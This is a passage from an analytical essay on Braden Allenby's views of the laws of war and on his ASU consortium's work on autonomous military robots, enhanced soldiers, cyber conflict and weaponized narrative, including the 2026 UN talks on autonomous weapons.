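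In *Technological change and the evolution of the law of war* (2016), the lawyer Rain Liivoja thinks the debate about new weapons neglects this kind of history. Lawyers have often asked whether existing law can cope with a new technology, but have seldom studied how the law developed alongside earlier ones. Besides rules on particular devices, he points to general rules that apply whatever the technology. For example, the 1977 Protocol forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is a crossbow or a drone.

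General rules and specific treaties also complement each other. The term "unnecessary suffering" is vague enough for states to argue about for decades, but in 1995 they agreed to a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, which settled the question for that weapon before its use became normal in war. The ICRC reports that states party to the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions have destroyed many millions of these weapons, although it also warns of recent reversals. Allenby and Mattick undervalue such treaties. Clearing a field of these weapons helps the farmer who walks across it, even if the legal definition of a battlefield is still uncertain.

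Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for those who defend the law's record. When Britain and the United States signed the 1977 Protocol, they declared that its new rules did not cover nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake. States seem more willing to ban weapons they can do without. Allenby is therefore right to doubt that the law will always adapt, but the main obstacle in this case is that powerful governments want to keep the weapons.

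### Obsolete or incomplete

Allenby's view of the laws of war changes from one text to the next. In 2012 he and Mattick called them an "already obsolete international regime". The 2013 slides describe them as "not entirely obsolete" but "already partial and incomplete". By 2014 he wanted neither to reject them nor to settle for minor adjustments.

The 2012 article is inconsistent. Shortly before calling the laws obsolete, Allenby and Mattick deny that the laws have become "completely inapplicable" and concede that some future wars will be traditional ones between states. They also describe nearly all the fundamental assumptions behind the laws as "at least potentially contingent". That cautious phrase does not show that the laws are obsolete, since any law rests on conditions that might change.

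The concession about wars between states has become more important since 2012. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began a long war between two national armies, with occupied territory and many prisoners, both of which the Geneva Conventions cover in detail. Drones and cyber operations have changed how the two armies fight, but captured soldiers still need food, medical care and protection from torture.

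Liivoja objects to the word "obsolete". He cites the Slate article alongside a January 2002 memorandum in which Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, advised President George W. Bush that the war on terrorism made the Geneva Conventions' strict limits on questioning prisoners obsolete. Allenby and Mattick wanted stronger protection against the effects of war, and their article does not defend abusing prisoners. But a government that thinks a law is obsolete may stop obeying it long before anyone has written a replacement. If the law is only incomplete, its existing rules still bind states while they fill the gaps.

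Allenby's most accurate description of the laws of war is "partial and incomplete". The rules on detention by armed groups are thin, states disagree about cyber attacks, and lawyers disagree about how far a war extends. These problems do not cast doubt on soldiers' duty to spare civilians and treat prisoners humanely.

### Allenby's remedy

In Slate, Allenby and Mattick call for an "adaptive institutional capability" that can recognise important changes as they happen, understand their effects in several areas at once, and respond responsibly. In the Bulletin, Allenby also calls for a deliberate international dialogue among a range of cultures and institutions, since many cultures helped develop the existing laws.

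The laws of war already include one adaptive institution, the weapons review required by Article 36 of the 1977 Protocol. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or adopts a new method of warfare, must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Solis cites this duty as evidence that the laws of war apply to new technologies. Officials can catch a problem before soldiers use the weapon, without waiting for a new treaty.

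But Article 36 reviews are much narrower than what Allenby wants. Each state examines its own weapons, usually in private, and two states may reach different conclusions about the same device. Reviewers ask whether an army could use the weapon lawfully, but they need not consider whether police will later use it at home or whether a rival will copy it. Allenby and Sarewitz place such effects at Levels II and III. States could improve the reviews by publishing more of them and inviting outsiders to comment, which would be a modest version of Allenby's proposal.

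Something like his international dialogue has also begun. Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa launched a global initiative on humanitarian law with the ICRC. The initiative's work includes adapting the law to new technologies and large-scale wars, according to the Global IHL Initiative's *Humanity in war*. In November 2026, the ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced guidance intended to turn political commitment into action. The *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026), adopted in Jordan on 7 December on behalf of the initiative's 133 member states, reaffirms their commitment to the existing rules.

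These governments represent the range of cultures that Allenby asked for, but they see the problem differently. The ICRC considers lack of respect for the law the most important threat to people in war. The Brussels Times' *International humanitarian law 'on brink of collapse', warns report* cites an estimate that hostilities killed more than 100,000 civilians a year in 2024 and 2025. A better theory of the battlefield would not stop an army from deliberately bombing a working hospital, which already breaks a clear rule.

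A full review could also make the law weaker. The ICRC complains that some states already stretch the definition of a military target and treat precautions for civilians as optional. Those states would take part in any new negotiation and might try to write their looser readings into the text. Every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions, and a replacement might take decades to win the same support. Allenby and Mattick propose no safeguard against this in their article, so it would be safer to add rules where there are gaps and leave the existing protections in force.

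## Robots, enhanced soldiers and cyber conflict in the consortium's work

In his May 2013 slides, Allenby put most of the consortium's subjects on one chart. The weapons it lists include lethal autonomous robots, telepathic helmets, cyborg insects, cyberspace conflict, and weapons that a soldier controls through a brain-computer link. Their missions include surveillance, assassination and sabotage.

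The rest of the chart covers wider changes. Under military culture, Allenby lists friction between warriors and gamers, between officers and enlisted personnel, and between soldiering and policing. Under the nature of conflict, he includes wars without clear limits in place or time and wider access to weapons of mass destruction. Under civil society, he lists shifts in economic and religious power, changes to democracy, and a public backlash against the armed forces.

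The chart works best as a checklist. An officer who wants to buy robots might see from it that their operators will need a career path, which tests of range and accuracy would not show. But Allenby doesn't weight the effects, so the officer can't tell which to consider first. Allenby's colleagues did most of the consortium's detailed work on these weapons.

### The 2011 article on robots

Gary Marchant, an ASU law professor, was the first author of the robotics group's article, *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*. Marchant and colleagues give four reasons why armies want robots: fewer soldiers can do the same job, an army can fight over a larger area, each soldier can see and strike farther, and machines can take over the most dangerous missions.

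A remote-controlled machine offers all four advantages. Armies also want autonomous machines, which make decisions without a human, because an enemy may jam the link between a robot and its operator, and some fights may happen too fast for the operator to keep up. The US Navy's Phalanx gun already finds and shoots down incoming missiles by itself. Aegis, a system that controls weapons on warships, has four settings, and in the last, called "casualty", it does whatever it calculates is necessary to save the ship.

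Marchant and colleagues also apply Allenby's levels to robots. At Level I, a robot that disarms a bomb saves the soldier who would otherwise have to approach it. They think saving soldiers' lives cannot fully explain the demand for robots, since generals in the First World War were willing to send 100,000 men at a time against machine guns. At Level II, they cite aversion to casualties and a shortage of recruits, both of which Allenby also lists in his slides. A ban on one kind of robot would not remove these pressures.

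They also question whether a "lethal autonomous robot" is a distinct technology. The same machine might carry cargo one day and a gun the next, and its hardware and software will keep improving regardless of what governments decide about weapons. They conclude that a law aimed at the technology may not address the intention to use it for killing, which is what matters.

The article is less convincing when it treats the arrival of such robots as certain, because demand for a weapon doesn't guarantee that engineers can deliver it on time. In 2001 the US Congress set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and the army fell far short.

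### Whether robots could obey the law

Ronald Arkin, the group's roboticist, had argued in a 2009 book that robots might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, and the article repeats his reasons. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information from many sources faster. It would not act out of fear or anger. Engineers could also design it to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore whatever does not fit their expectations. That tendency may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could also report any war crimes they recorded.

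The first reason is the strongest, but it is no argument for autonomy. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop because waiting could get him killed. A robot could wait because no soldier is in danger, even if a person controls it remotely and decides whether to fire. Arkin's points about speed and emotion are relevant to autonomy, though in 2011 they were predictions about machines that nobody had built.

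The article also presents the opposing case. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubted that robots could distinguish soldiers from civilians at close range. The philosopher Robert Sparrow thought judgments of proportionality depended too much on context for machines to make them reliably in the foreseeable future. Another philosopher, Peter Asaro, worried that leaders who could send machines instead of citizens would try less hard to avoid war.

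Sparrow also asked who would be responsible if a robot committed a war crime. Suppose a robot shoots surrendering soldiers. Its programmer may have warned the army that it makes mistakes, and the commander may have had no way to foresee this one. Asaro doubted that anyone could meaningfully punish the robot, because deterrence and rehabilitation make little sense for a machine. Marchant and colleagues take no side on Sparrow's argument, but suggest that civilian programmers might be liable if they had failed to make the robot recognise a white flag. In 1991 Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island tried to surrender to an unarmed American drone, waving makeshift white flags at it as it helped a battleship aim its guns.

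The gap in responsibility is probably narrower than Sparrow suggests. A court could hold a commander responsible for recklessly sending an unpredictable weapon into a town, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake. But the prosecutor would have to prove that the commander knew the risk, which is hard when teams of programmers have written millions of lines of code that no single person understands, and even harder if the robot has changed its behaviour by learning.

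### Dialogue or a ban

Marchant and colleagues call for national and international talks before armies deploy such robots, and set out several options. A government could change its own policies or rules of engagement. States could sign a treaty restricting the development, testing, purchase, deployment, transfer or use of the robots. They could also turn to soft law, such as codes of conduct, guidelines and similar norms that are not legally binding.

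The article's examples of soft law come mostly from outside robotics. At Asilomar in California in 1975, scientists drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering, which researchers around the world followed. In the Australia Group, officials from 41 countries coordinated export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons without a binding obligation. States could also begin with a framework convention, a weak agreement that they strengthen over time, as they did with the treaty on the ozone layer.

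The article recommends no single option, but it leans towards soft law at first because treaties are slow to negotiate and hard to enforce. In ASU News' *Article by law professor looks at implications of lethal autonomous military robots*, Marchant said the group was not calling for a ban. Allenby was blunter in his 2013 slides, where he wrote that "Just say no!" fails. He gives no argument for that claim there, though he warns in his history of Königgrätz of what can happen to a state that holds a technology back.

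In 2012 Human Rights Watch, working with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The report directly answered several of Arkin's points. A soldier has to understand a person's intentions to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and Human Rights Watch said a robot could not do this. It also argued that removing emotion would remove compassion as well as anger, so a dictator could order robots to fire on a crowd without fearing refusal. Human Rights Watch shared the worries about responsibility and about wars becoming easier to start.

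The claim that a robot could never judge intentions seems weaker after more than a decade of rapid progress in artificial intelligence. The argument about dictators has held up better, because it would apply even to a robot that read intentions perfectly. Despite their slogans, the two camps also had some common ground. Human Rights Watch wanted roboticists to adopt a professional code of conduct, which was one of the soft-law measures in the 2011 article.

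"Just say no!" has sometimes worked. Marchant and colleagues themselves cite the campaign against landmines, where outsiders persuaded governments to ban a weapon, although the United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans their use and transfer, but not their development or stockpiling. Allenby's slogan is too sweeping, because states can refuse one use of a technology while keeping the technology itself.

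Autonomous robots are harder to ban than blinding lasers, though. Armies could give up blinding lasers without losing much, but many see autonomy as essential against an enemy who jams their signals. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance. Human Rights Watch described a South Korean sentry robot that needed a human command to fire but reportedly also had an automatic mode. An inspector could not know which mode it would be in after the inspection. Even a human veto may give little control if the operator has only half a second to use it, as with one American system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells.

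### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have adopted some of the softer measures since the article appeared. In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued a directive requiring autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the protocol on blinding lasers, endorsed eleven non-binding principles on autonomous weapons. Marchant and colleagues had suggested that rules on robots could be added to this convention.

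Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 governments favoured binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), and the convention requires all 128 member states to agree.

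Countries at the conference pledged to "launch the elaboration" of an international instrument over the next two years, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, said the work should identify which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states can only regulate. Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing. It had warned before the meeting, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

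Marchant and colleagues were right that a treaty would be slow. But they wanted governments to agree on some form of oversight before deployment, and by the time of the Geneva meeting the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East was already causing alarm. Neither the talks and non-binding principles nor the campaign for a ban had produced firm limits in time, largely because the states with the most advanced weapons did not want to be bound.

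Some observers and former officers now suggest negotiating outside the convention, as states did for the landmine treaty, so that no single state could block a text. But the main producers of autonomous weapons might refuse to join, as several large military powers did with landmines.

### Enhanced soldiers

When ASU announced the consortium in 2009, Allenby asked in *Organization analyzes how new war weapons will impact society* what would happen to a perfectly enhanced soldier after the war: "do we 'de-enhance' them?" The question is easy to answer for a pill that keeps a pilot awake, since its effects wear off, but much harder for surgery or genetic changes. The army might have to choose between operating on a healthy veteran and releasing someone with military abilities into civilian life.

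Allenby's 2013 slides list techniques of both kinds, including direct links between the brain and a weapon, drugs that reduce empathy or the risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, and ways to control memory. They also list magnetic stimulation of the brain to change moral judgment, and genetically or surgically modified "supersoldiers" who can see ultraviolet or infrared light. The slides also include screening recruits to find those who would suit special operations or be prone to trauma, which selects people without enhancing them.

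The techniques that alter empathy and moral judgment raise some of the same problems as robots. If an army dulls a soldier's compassion and he then shoots a prisoner, a court would have to decide how to divide the blame between him and the officers who approved the treatment. Allenby names these techniques but proposes no rules for them.

Maxwell Mehlman, the law professor who later directed the consortium, and the philosophers Patrick Lin and Keith Abney proposed rules for enhancing soldiers in *Enhanced Warfighters* (2013). They argued that civilian medical ethics does not fit the armed forces well, because soldiers accept risks and follow orders in ways that patients do not. Under their framework, an enhancement must serve a legitimate military purpose, be necessary, and have benefits that outweigh its risks. Armies must also respect soldiers' dignity, keep the burdens on them as light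 as possible, share those burdens fairly, seek consent, be open about what they are doing, and hold superiors accountable.

An army might offer its scouts eye surgery to let them see infrared light. Night-vision goggles do much the same job and come off after a patrol, so the surgery would probably fail the test of necessity. Consent is harder to judge. A scout who refuses may lose his place in the unit, even if his commander sincerely believes the scout has a free choice. Consent was a real problem during the Gulf War, when American regulators let the military give troops some unapproved protective drugs without their informed consent.

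The framework is more practical for an army than Allenby's list, but it concentrates on the soldier and the mission. Allenby's question about veterans is broader, because the results would also affect employers, insurers and families.

### Cyber conflict

George Lucas, the ethicist who organised the consortium's workshop in Monterey, tried to set moral limits on cyber attacks. In *Permissible Preventive Cyberwar* (2014), he allowed such an attack under three conditions. The dispute must be grave enough to justify conventional war in principle. The weapon must target only the enemy's military capabilities, particularly those the enemy would use against the attacker. The attacker must also have sincerely tried to settle the dispute by other means, and further delay must risk making matters worse.

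The Stuxnet worm came close to meeting the second condition, because it spread to many computers but physically damaged only a particular kind of equipment. Shutting down a city's electricity to put pressure on its government would not meet it. Lucas took his conditions from the traditional principles of just cause, distinction and last resort. His work suggests that these principles can still be used to judge cyber attacks, at least destructive ones, which counts against Allenby's claim that new technology has undermined the old framework.

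Allenby then turned to conflict that need not involve physical destruction. In January 2017, he and Joel Garreau introduced the term "weaponized narrative" in *Weaponized Narrative Is the New Battlespace*, for Defense One. They meant the use of disinformation and other stories to divide a society and weaken its institutions and will. According to Allenby and Garreau, people overwhelmed by information retreat into simple stories that give them an identity. They then distrust outsiders and resist contrary facts, which makes them easier for a foreign power to manipulate. The method is cheap and unlikely to provoke a military response.

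In his *White Paper on Weaponized Narrative* (2017), Allenby argued that psychology, social media and artificial intelligence had made manipulation far more effective. He acknowledged that propaganda is very old, citing British posters from the First World War about German soldiers bayoneting Belgian babies, and that divisions among Americans may have been as bad in earlier periods. He also held that Russia and China had begun to wage what he calls civilizational conflict, which draws on a whole civilization, including its finance, culture and infrastructure as well as its armies.

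His evidence for the change is uneven. He cites *Unrestricted Warfare*, by two Chinese officers, which was not official Chinese doctrine, and an article by the Russian general Valery Gerasimov, which many specialists read mainly as an account of what Gerasimov believed the West was doing. In *The Age of Weaponized Narrative, or, Where Have You Gone, Walter Cronkite?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Allenby noted that experts disagreed on whether targeted political messages had decided the Brexit vote or the 2016 American election, then called this "beside the point". Whether they had is very important to a claim that such messages are a powerful weapon. Gregory Eady and colleagues, writing in Nature Communications in 2023, found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter in 2016 and changes in Americans' attitudes or voting.

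That study covered one platform and one campaign, and it doesn't rule out effects from stolen emails or from years of smaller operations. It also doesn't contradict Allenby's more careful claim in the white paper that Russia exploited American divisions but did not create them. He argues that the long-term defence is therefore to repair weaknesses at home, and he recommends better journalism and work on racial tension and the lack of economic mobility.

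Calling all this warfare is risky. Garreau and Allenby counted Brexit among the campaigns that combined domestic causes with known or suspected Russian influence. A government that took the idea further could treat its own voters' opinions as enemy action and its critics as a security problem. Garreau and Allenby also urged the United States to use weaponized narrative for its own purposes, which is hard to reconcile with Allenby's wish to protect a politics based on reason and informed citizens.

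Allenby's advice on infrastructure is more practical. In 2022 ASU's Fulton Schools reported his view that engineers should be required to design, build and run infrastructure to be less vulnerable to cyber attack, which a water company, for example, can do without deciding whether its country is at war. He does not appear to have published anything more on civilizational conflict in 2025 or 2026.

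### Allenby's influence on his colleagues

The clearest trace of Allenby's ideas in the consortium's work is the robot article's passage on Levels I and II, which cites a 2007 paper of his. But Allenby co-wrote the article and may well have written that passage himself, so it is weak evidence that he had persuaded his co-authors.

In the rest of the article, the technical case comes from Arkin's book, and the discussion of soft law resembles Marchant's earlier work on regulating nanotechnology and cites some of it. Mehlman, Lin and Abney started from medical and military ethics, and Lucas from the just war tradition, and none of the four needed the three levels to reach their conclusions.

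It is unclear from the dates whether Allenby's ideas shaped the consortium's work. The thrust groups on robots and enhanced soldiers were already working in 2009, two years before *The Techno-Human Condition*, so the book cannot have inspired them. But Allenby had set out the levels by 2007, and he chaired the consortium from the start. His 2015 anthology, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists among his books, covers the same fields as the consortium, but as its editor he may have collected other people's work without having shaped it.

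Allenby probably had more influence on which questions the consortium asked than on how its members answered them. He had founded it to address questions like the one the robot article raises about what will happen when police forces and other civilian bodies acquire military robots. He also helped bring together people who might not otherwise have worked together. Lin told ASU News that the group's range of expertise had made the robot article possible, and that he expected similar collaborations on human enhancement and cyber warfare.
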